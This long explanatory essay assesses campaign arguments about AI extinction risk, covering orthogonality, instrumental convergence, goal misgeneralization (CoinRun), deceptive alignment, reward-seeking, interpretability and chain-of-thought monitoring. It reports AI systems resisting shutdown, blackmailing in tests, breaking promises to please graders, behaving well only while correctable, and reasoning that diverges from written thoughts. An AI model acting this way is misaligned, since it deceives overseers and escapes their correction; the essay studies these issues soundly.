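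PauseAI explains instrumental convergence better than orthogonality. It uses the term, explains three sub-goals (gaining resources, surviving and preserving its goals), and links each to reported behaviour of existing systems. The reasoning is sound, but the wording is stronger than Bostrom's. PauseAI says AIs tend to pursue these sub-goals "given any high-level goal", while Bostrom wrote of a wide range of goals, and it writes "will not want" where he wrote "likely". A single exception, such as an AI whose goal is to switch itself off, would refute PauseAI's wording but not Bostrom's.

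A larger change comes in the heading above this passage, "Why most goals are bad news for humans". There are now three claims in play:

- A superintelligence could have almost any goal.
- Most of the goals it could have would be dangerous.
- The goal it actually has will probably be dangerous.

Instrumental convergence helps justify the step from the first claim to the second, but neither it nor orthogonality supports the step from the second to the third. The share of possible goals that are dangerous matters only if developers produce goals by something like a random draw. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but printed pages rarely are, because writers don't choose their letters at random.

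PauseAI argues for the missing step just before the heading. It writes that nobody knows how to get a machine to want what people want, or what goals a machine will have after training. If that is right, developers are closer to picking a machine's goals at random than to choosing them. But the phrase about training and prompting weakens this argument, because it implies that developers and users have some influence over the goal. The claim that most goals are bad news therefore depends on the premise that nobody knows what goals training will produce.

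PauseAI also warns that a superintelligence could be disastrous if its goal were "even a little different" from the intended one. Thorstad (2026) counters in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly catastrophic. The danger depends on which part of the goal is wrong. An AI that got everything right except the value of human life would also have only one flaw, but it might kill everyone. PauseAI is therefore right to say "could", but a reader may easily take the warning to mean that any error would be fatal.

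### Extinction as a side effect

PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, and Otto Barten, director of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, wrote an article calling for a pause. They ask why a superintelligence would want to make humanity extinct, and answer that it might not want to. Humanity could disappear as "a mere side effect" of whatever the AI was doing, as other species do when people grow food or expand their economies. *The Compendium* and PauseAI's web page make the same comparison, and PauseAI observes that people don't hate animals but do have uses for their habitats.

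This is one of the better short versions. It dispels the image of an angry robot and conveys the sub-goal of gaining resources without technical vocabulary. Anyone who remembers it can answer the first question most people ask.

The idea that an AI could use humans as material is only half of the technical argument. Bostrom and MIRI also treat humans as possible threats to an AI. An AI that expected people to switch it off would have reason to act against them deliberately, and they could not save themselves by keeping out of its way. PauseAI makes that point separately, in its passage on survival.

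The comparison also fits milder outcomes, since pigeons do well in cities that nobody built for them. Barten and Meindertsma get from harm to extinction by assuming that the AI pushes its goals "to their limits". People rarely do this with their own goals, partly because they want many things at once, including forests. Barten and Meindertsma needed the argument about the machine with its 32 paperclips here, because it gives a reason why even a small goal might have no natural limit.

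They improve on "any goal" in one respect, because they explain where a bad goal might come from. A malicious person could supply it, someone could fail to think it through, or it could be corrupted during training or use. A reader can ask how likely each of these is, which is hard to do for all possible goals.

### Why one rogue AI might be enough

Later on its page, PauseAI offers a second argument, meant to work even if self-preservation is rare. People copy and modify the AI models they find useful and discard the others. PauseAI admits that this process selects for usefulness and need not produce anything that wants to take over. But it argues that if developers keep trying new variants and prompts, one AI will eventually try to preserve itself, and "a single rogue AI is all it takes".

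The first half is arithmetic. If each variant has one chance in a thousand of trying to preserve itself, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one out of *n* variants will try is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 63% for a thousand variants and over 99% for five thousand. The weak point is the assumption of independence. Developers make many variants from the same few models, so a fault in one variant is likely to be in others made from the same model. The result might be no rogue AIs for a long time and then a great many at once.

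Evolution does little to explain why AI models would try to preserve themselves, though PauseAI presents the argument in evolutionary terms. In nature, organisms that survive leave offspring, but people decide which AI models to copy, as PauseAI itself points out. They would presumably drop a model that openly resisted shutdown. Their choices would favour self-preservation only in models that hid it or were useful enough for people to tolerate it.

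The second half goes from an AI that tries to preserve itself to one that takes over, which skips two obstacles. The first is containment. Thousands of weak systems could try to escape and fail. PauseAI argues elsewhere on the page that companies give AI systems access to the internet, and that a superintelligence might behave well until it was certain it could get rid of anyone who might switch it off. Those are reasons to doubt that anyone could contain a superintelligence, but they don't apply to an arbitrary variant. A rogue AI that takes over has to be one of the most capable systems, and developers train far fewer of those, so *n* is smaller.

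The other obstacle is other AIs. If one of a thousand systems goes wrong, the other 999 could help to stop it. In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a world with many superhuman AIs, only some of them aligned. In their simplest model, the AIs bargain, the aligned ones get resources in proportion to their numbers, and humanity survives on that share. A single rogue AI in such a world would achieve little.

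They then give reasons to doubt the model. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. The aligned ones might be weaker, if making a system safe also makes it less capable. The misaligned ones might also find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned AIs around. The last possibility would prove PauseAI right. A single AI could release an engineered virus, and well-behaved AIs, however many there were, would help only if they could stop it spreading. Whether one rogue AI is enough therefore depends on how much easier attack is than defence, which PauseAI does not discuss in its argument.

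### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The best-known philosophical attack on the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), accepts the thesis but disputes its use in the standard argument for existential risk. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both but argue that "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escapes human control needs general intelligence, like a person's but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what matters. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a goal that someone has supplied. If they are right, both premises can be true without supporting the conclusion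 that AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a much-improved Go program. In the usual story, it can work out that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. But it apparently can't consider that promises are worth keeping, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon see no reason for this limit. They think a machine that can reason about its power supply as well as the board should also be able to question the point of winning.

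The obvious reply is that the thesis is about what an agent pursues, not what it can think about. AlphaGo+++ could consider every item on Müller and Cannon's list, write a decent essay about promises, and still choose whatever action gave it the best chance of winning. Müller and Cannon anticipate this reply and call it moral insight without moral motivation, which they think needs its own defence. They have a point, since people do sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it. But people usually do so because the goal conflicts with something else they care about, and a machine that cared only about Go would have no such conflict. Bales and colleagues add that history has examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals.

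Even on Müller and Cannon's view, an AI that thought harder about ethics would not guarantee human survival. They remark in passing that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though perhaps without harming anybody.

Their objection is stronger against "An AI could have any goal" when that claim is read as a forecast. If thinking tends to make systems drop some goals and keep others, the goals of very intelligent systems will not be spread evenly across all imaginable goals.

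### Nobody draws goals at random

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence by asking what an agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He found tendencies, whereas others had claimed something close to a rule. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a later paper on AI and human override, he finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but does not find that seeking power in general is convergent.

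Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the older claim. He agrees that power often has little predictive value, because nobody can say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. Whether a library is more useful to a robot than a workshop, for example, depends on the robot's goal. But he argues that the prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose, in the example of the robot at the junction, that there were a second shutdown button at the far end of the corridor. The robot could then reach all four endings from there, and apart from the delay, none of the 24 goals would count against going. An agent with absolute power could similarly reach any outcome. Instrumental convergence may therefore be little help in predicting the behavior of today's systems but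 a good deal of help in predicting that of a superintelligence, which is what worries the campaigns.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI's circumstances could also strengthen the argument. If people kept replacing AIs with better models, took what they produced and blocked most of their goals, those AIs would have more to gain from power than an AI that people left alone.

Thorstad thinks that even this would not be enough. An agent might not pursue power that would be useful to it, or might pursue power without causing catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Someone who predicts catastrophe has to show that an AI would care so little about such things that it would accept humanity's ruin to gain power.

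Thorstad doubts that language models are like that. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, so the crudest version of the story is out of date. But it is weak evidence of how a model will act because, as readers of *The Compendium* noted, some chatbots have carried out harmful acts that they refused to explain.

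Bales and colleagues raise a more basic problem, which they credit to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The goals of real systems will depend on what their makers intend, what the technology allows and what data they are trained on. Both theses could therefore be true of goals in general but irrelevant to the few goals that developers are likely to produce. The same objection applies to the sceptics, since Gallow's results also assume that goals are drawn at random.

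The same point applies to the robot, because the score of 18 to 6 counts all 24 goals as equally likely. An engineer who wanted a robot that accepted shutdown would try to give it one of the six goals that lead it to accept. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may still be hard to find one that gives the system no reason to seek power in harmful ways.

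## How inner alignment became "we don't know how to make it want what we want"

PauseAI says developers can't simply choose a safe goal for an AI and don't even know "what goals the machines will pursue after we train them". If they could choose one, it would matter little that most possible goals are dangerous. Researchers divide the problem of giving an AI the intended goal into outer and inner alignment, but neither PauseAI nor ControlAI does so on its page.

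### How the right objective can produce the wrong goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defined the outer and inner alignment problems and explained how an AI trained on the right objective can learn the wrong goal.

To train a neural network, developers write an objective, a formula for scoring what the network does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score. Some of the resulting networks might themselves search through possible plans and choose whichever rates best by an internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, after the Greek for "below". Its internal standard is whatever happened to earn high scores in training, not something the developers wrote.

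Some useful systems don't search in this way. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers generally resemble the bottle cap. Developers might not need to solve the inner problem if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from forming, but according to the paper, researchers understand very little about when mesa-optimizers form.

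For a network that does search, the outer alignment problem is the gap between what the programmers intended and the objective they wrote, and the inner one is the gap between that objective and the one the network's search uses.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward in every maze, and more training on the same mazes won't favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent might go to the door, or it might navigate just as skilfully to a red object.

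The paper gives several reasons why training might favour the wrong goal. A goal that only has to work in training can be simpler than the real objective, and it may take less computation to pursue. A network may also learn it first. A network pursuing a stand-in for the objective has to predict how its actions affect the stand-in, and one pursuing the objective itself may also have to work out how the two are connected. Because learning proceeds by small improvements, a network might become good at pursuing the stand-in before it has any use for knowing that connection.

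The usual illustration is human evolution and the taste for sugar. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the example from junk food to sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. The example is meant to show that such failures are also hard to predict, since even someone who knew exactly what evolution was selecting for would have had little chance of foreseeing artificial sweeteners.

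Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy, with the example of people who decide not to have children, but they add in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this kind of failure is possible. They also describe an important difference, which is that an AI can learn about its objective from its surroundings. Language models, for instance, learn from text that includes descriptions of how developers train such models. Early humans had no way to find out that genes existed, so evolution could have made them care about their genes only by building that idea into their brains from birth.

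This makes the analogy a weaker forecast, since the AI could at least learn the intended goal. But an AI that can work out what its trainers want can also do it for reasons of its own.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of an AI that keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

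Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, and in every level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

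Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right, which had always led to the coin before.

They also tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the end wall by making that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. But the part of the system that estimates how well a game is going rated positions beside the wall highest, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these ratings. The agent had therefore learned two different wrong goals, one in the part that acts and another in the part that evaluates. This makes it harder to say what the agent "wanted", though its goal plainly wasn't the coin.

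An agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better. Someone who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the agent was trying to get the coin and often failing.

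Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in both cases the researchers already knew which two goals the agent had confused. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Its training hadn't settled whether colour or shape mattered, and its trainers might not have considered the question.

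The experiment doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, as Langosco and colleagues point out. It may have learned only a set of habits that moved it to the right. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing an unintended goal, but it provides little evidence about whether a trained AI would form long-term plans of its own.

### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

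In CoinRun, anyone can expose the wrong goal by moving the coin. Deceptive alignment would be much harder to expose, because the AI would behave well whenever it thought its trainers might still correct it.

Hubinger and colleagues explain the reasoning with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the trainers can correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on either of those runs, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A both times, they will leave its goal alone, and it can go to B on the remaining three runs. The robot should therefore go to A on the first two runs, and it gains more by waiting if it expects more runs after training.

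"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The AI's goal must extend beyond the next correction, or it would have no reason to protect that goal. It must know that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and roughly what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of correction to end.

Hubinger and colleagues admit it isn't clear when training would produce a goal that extends that far, though they think it could happen if the task required planning across episodes. They have less doubt that an AI could learn about its own situation. An AI that forecasts the prices of technology shares, for example, might work out its situation by reading about current AI systems.

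If these conditions hold, passing a test is weaker evidence of alignment than the trainers would like. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or deceptively aligned, and that either kind would certainly pass. After a thousand passes, the two possibilities are still equally likely. The tests still catch AIs that misbehave openly and deceptive ones that fail to recognise a test. But they become less informative as AIs get better at recognising tests, so the evidence is weakest for the most capable systems.

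### Do the wrong goals outnumber the right ones?

None of this shows that a wrong goal is likely. A common argument that it is likely relies on counting possible goals. Hubinger and colleagues reason that more goals match the objective only in training than match it everywhere, so some of those wrong goals will probably be simpler than any right one. Others have used a similar argument for deceptive alignment. They argue that an AI that behaves well in training is probably deceptive, because almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to behave well, while only a few goals are the ones its developers intended.

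Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked this reasoning in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argued that the same method would prove that neural networks can't work at all. Of the possible networks that fit a given set of training examples, far more give nonsense on new examples than answer them correctly. Yet trained networks usually do well on new examples. The number of possibilities would matter only if training picked among them more or less evenly, and it doesn't. Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a network has a separate slot for its goal, which training could fill with any goal.

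Evan Hubinger, the 2019 paper's first author, replied that they were counting the wrong things. He instead counts the programs, or settings of a network's internal numbers, that could produce a behaviour. Far more settings can produce a simple behaviour than can produce a particular kind of nonsense, so by this count trained networks should do well on new examples, and they do. The count alone doesn't show whether deceptive networks are simple in this sense.

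Belrose and Pope are right about the count, but their example concerns new cases that resemble the old ones, and the CoinRun agent had no trouble with new levels of the usual kind. It failed when something that had always accompanied the reward no longer did. Even then, it pursued a goal that was easy to learn and had always earned the reward, rather than the intended goal or one of the countless bizarre ones that would have fitted its training equally well. A better forecast would therefore depend on which goals are easiest to learn from the training that developers actually use, and it might differ between systems.

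### What the short versions merge

PauseAI describes the alignment problem as "getting an AI to want what we want". Developers can fail at this because they reward the wrong thing or because the AI learns the wrong thing from the right reward. ControlAI writes that there is no reliable way to prevent dangerous behaviour in AI "or to set its goals precisely". That could also mean either problem, since setting a goal involves both choosing it and getting the AI to adopt it.

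Both statements are true or nearly true as worded. An AI with a dangerous goal is dangerous whether the mistake was in the objective or in the learning. The two kinds of mistake can also be hard to tell apart. On levels where the coin is always at the right, a reward for getting the coin is in effect a reward for going right, so one could blame the CoinRun agent's failure on the developers' choice of levels.

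Activists could have kept the distinction between outer and inner alignment in a few words. In *The Problem*, MIRI compares outer alignment to the old warning to be careful what you wish for, and inner alignment to the warning that summoning a demon doesn't make it obey. PauseAI keeps one piece of the outer problem. In its passage on what could go wrong even after someone solves alignment, it imagines an AI that does what its operator wants rather than what the operator asks.

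The distinction also helps in judging examples. In 2016 OpenAI described an AI trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Langosco and colleagues suggest looking at the score in such cases. The boat-racing AI scored highly on the reward it had trained on, so the fault lay in the reward, whereas the CoinRun agent had learned the wrong goal, since it scored badly once the coin moved.

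PauseAI supports its claim with a video of examples of AI systems "learning to want the wrong thing". Taken literally, that phrase fits the CoinRun agent better than the boat, which learned exactly what it was rewarded for. But PauseAI's page doesn't list the rewards these systems received, so a reader can't tell whether the developer in a given example asked for the wrong thing or the system learned something nobody had asked for.

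PauseAI's example of ChaosGPT involves a different danger. Someone connected GPT-4 to a program called AutoGPT, which let it act without further human help, and instructed it to destroy humanity. According to PauseAI, it searched the internet for the most destructive weapon, found the Tsar Bomba, a 50-megaton nuclear bomb, and tweeted about it. ChaosGPT was following its user's instructions, not a bad goal it had picked up in training, so better inner alignment with its user's wishes would only have made it follow them more faithfully. A model that refuses such requests, or some control over who can use it, might have prevented this. PauseAI doesn't present ChaosGPT as a training failure, but its earlier remark that an AI's goal depends on how people train and prompt it makes training failures and harmful instructions look like the same danger.

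### "Then train it better"

The obvious reply to "we don't know how to make it want what we want" is that developers should train it better. "Train it better" can mean several things, and only some of them need an answer that the short versions leave out.

Making an AI "want what we want" might mean that developers should reward the right thing. The reply requires distinguishing outer from inner alignment, because CoinRun's designers did reward the right thing and their agent still learned the wrong goal. A campaigner who has read only PauseAI's page can say that nobody knows how to make an AI want what we want, but can't explain why a correct reward wouldn't be enough. The CoinRun example would explain this in about three sentences.

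It might instead mean that developers should test the AI thoroughly before they release it. Answering this doesn't require the distinction, because PauseAI already warns in plain words that an AI might "behave nicely until it is certain that it can get rid of you". But PauseAI uses this warning to explain why people couldn't simply switch off a superintelligence, so a reader may not notice that it is also a reason to doubt training and testing.

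Someone else may say that by the time it matters, researchers will have learned how to make AI want what we want. This objection requires no theory of goals. A campaigner can reply that developers should wait until researchers know how, which is what PauseAI is asking for.

The strongest version of this objection is that developers should use more varied training, since this worked so well in CoinRun. Hubinger and colleagues expected this approach to be very difficult for complicated goals. Suppose training tends to reach shorter goals first, measured in bits. A goal *n* bits long then has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 shorter alternatives, which is about a million for 20 bits and a trillion for 40. For each alternative, developers need a training situation in which it scores worse than the intended goal. But one situation can eliminate many alternatives at once. If each situation eliminated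 half of those that remained, 40 situations would eliminate all trillion. The large number is therefore less discouraging than it looks, though developers might still fail to think of the right situations or to score them correctly.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to improve how Anthropic's models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as a chance to sabotage a competing AI's work. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

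Kutasov and colleagues got a further improvement from training on examples quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens (short pieces of text) of these examples improved test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. They also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%.

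This is good evidence that developers can influence more than the exact behaviour they train on. But test scores can mislead, because training on near-copies of the test improved its results without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. All these results measure what the models did, which is not quite the same as measuring their goals.

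*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the maze with the red doors. Two models first learned from different documents, each describing the values that the model should have. Both then went through identical alignment training but ended up with different values. The same examples of good behaviour can evidently support more than one set of values, as the red doors supported more than one goal. The result is also encouraging, because it suggests that developers can influence which values a model takes from the examples by explaining those values first.

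Varied training has a more serious problem if an AI learns to aim at the reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). During training, an automated grader scores an AI's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, an AI that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers, so the researchers made the two disagree. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and breaking it to finish a task.

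They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. It kept its promises mainly when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The researchers had also tried the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. But the released o3 did have safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

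Moving the coin fixed the CoinRun agent because going right then stopped earning points. An AI that correctly guesses what its grader wants keeps earning points however the developers vary its training. Højmark and colleagues conclude that more varied training may not remove this habit, because it produces no behaviour for training to penalise. If the AI seeks reward only to protect some other goal, it is deceptively aligned. It might also seek reward for its own sake, in which case its behaviour would be hard to predict when nothing was grading it.

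More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, models mathematically how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as pleasing the grader. The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. Toy models leave out a great deal, so this is more a reason to look for the effect in real systems than evidence of how strong it is there.

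Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and that 60% of the confident answers are correct but only 40% of the others. If training keeps the correct answers and teaches the model to imitate them, 60% of its answers will sound confident after one round, even though nobody rewarded confidence. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial system in which a trait has no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany rewarded choices and less common when it tended to accompany the others. If no available choice showed the trait, training could not change how common it was. Going right in CoinRun spread in much the same way, because it accompanied reaching the coin.

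By the end of the year, Anthropic had become less optimistic about its alignment training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, where only some methods carried over to new situations. It also comes close to ControlAI's claim that there is no reliable way to set an AI's goals, with the emphasis on "reliable". PauseAI says people don't know how to make machines want what people want. That now sounds a little too absolute, because developers have methods that sometimes work. But they can't yet tell from good behaviour alone whether a method has changed an AI's goals or only taught it what its graders like.

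## "AI is grown, not built": how opacity reached the public

If developers can't tell from an AI's behaviour whether training gave it the intended goal, they might try looking inside it instead. According to the premise about opacity, they can't yet see well enough for that to work. ControlAI put opacity at the centre of its pitch to lawmakers, in the phrase "AI is grown, not built". PauseAI's flyer doesn't mention it, and PauseAI's page on extinction risk had no passage about it in February 2026, but these are only two of the group's documents and don't show that it dropped the premise.

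### From The Compendium to the House of Lords

Leticia García Martínez, a policy advisor at ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Her guide for other campaigners, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives "AI is grown, not built" as its first example of a memorable argument and cites pages 16 to 18 of *The Compendium* for it. She reasons that politicians who back a campaign have to explain why in their own words, so they need lines they can remember. She explains the phrase by contrasting ordinary software, which engineers write line by line, with neural networks, which learn from data.

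Leahy had already used a similar phrase when he discussed *The Compendium* with the Future of Life Institute in November 2024. The part of the interview headed "AI is grown, not written" lasted nearly 22 minutes. ControlAI makes the point in two sentences on its public page, describing AI systems as "grown, more like an organism".

The comparison is also common outside the campaigns. Yudkowsky and Soares called the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted", and Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from another book, uses "grown, not programmed". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that his co-founder Chris Olah likes to say these systems are "grown more than they are built". Olah's wording is more careful than the slogan. Amodei explains that developers choose the network's basic design, its data and its training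 method, much as a gardener chooses a species and puts up a trellis, and that the detailed structure then emerges by itself. The slogan leaves out the developers' choices, but few listeners will conclude that AI needs no engineers.

By January 2026 the phrase had reached the House of Lords. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Foster told peers on 8 January that modern AI systems are "not built in a piece-by-piece fashion, like a machine, but grown". She concluded that no one understands them, not even their developers. In a second debate three weeks later, Lord Clement-Jones said that AI systems "are grown through processes their creators cannot interpret" (Hansard, 2026). Foster thanked ControlAI for its support in the second debate, and Lord Fairfax, who opened the first, thanked it for help with his speech. Clement-Jones didn't credit anyone for a briefing,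 and he could have come across the phrase elsewhere during his nine years as co-chair of a parliamentary group on AI.

Both peers made it slightly less accurate. Developers understand the training process quite well, since they wrote the algorithm, but researchers can interpret only parts of the resulting network.

Lawmakers had also heard the opposite claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the episode in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on their book's website. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known the claim was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had repeated it to US senators, later conceded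 under questioning that it wasn't true. ControlAI's slogan is much more accurate than what the firm had told the same Parliament.

### Why reading the weights does not reveal a goal

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each one sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. When someone types a question, the program turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the first layer's weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule and passes the results to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate results activations. The last layer produces a score for every word that could come next.

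Developers can print out every weight and activation in a model, but the printout would contain billions of unlabeled numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number meant, because they had put each one there for a reason.

Labelling the numbers one at a time doesn't work either, because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, the small units that make up each layer. Suppose a network has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It could use (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for taxes and (−0.5, −0.87) for rain. These pairs are easy to tell apart, but a researcher who watches only the first neuron sees −0.5 for both taxes and rain, and neither neuron stands for a single concept. Amodei writes that when Anthropic looked inside language models,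 it found that most neurons mixed concepts in this way, a phenomenon called superposition.

A goal is harder to find than a concept because it need not be stored in any one place. It might show only in how thousands of parts combine to favour some actions over others. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun had no number labelled "coin" or "go right". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to explaining a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who asks how it works doesn't want to hear about quantum fields, even though physics describes the gears completely. Similarly, an AI's weights describe it completely, but at too low a level to show what its goals are.

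### What researchers can find inside a model

Researchers have partly untangled the jumble. A technique called a sparse autoencoder searches for features, which are combinations of neurons that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When they turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

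Researchers can sometimes also follow a chain of features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activates a feature for Texas, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Amodei expects there to be millions of these chains, but when he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number by hand.

Interpretability can also find faults. In late 2024, many chatbots answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that some of the strongest activations in a small model giving this answer were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded at the demonstration, but he points out that the same bug in a five-line program would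 have been trivial to fix.

In the test closest to the campaigns' concern, an exercise at Anthropic, one team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. That is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find and humans had planted the flaw.

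By 2026 developers were using such tools on their strongest models. Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* (2026), a handout for meetings with American lawmakers, cites Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which internal analysis found active representations of deception that never appeared in the model's visible reasoning. These representations don't prove that the model was planning to deceive, since a model summarising a detective novel presumably has them too. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the model is using the concept for.

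Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would reliably reveal problems such as lying and power-seeking. In the same essay, he bet that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, and worried that powerful AI might arrive first. Lord Markham seemed to have something similar in mind when he spoke after Clement-Jones in the Lords. He opposed a one-sided moratorium and proposed heavy spending on "opening up the models, checking that they really are aligned". The spending is worthwhile, but relying on it as a safeguard for today's systems assumes that somebody already knows how to do the checking.

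### Reading what a model writes

The chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, is an easier place to look. Developers can have a person or another AI read it for signs of trouble.

This is a different kind of check, because activations are part of the computation that produces the answer, while the written reasoning is a product of that computation. A model might work something out without writing it down, or write reasons that played little part in its decision.

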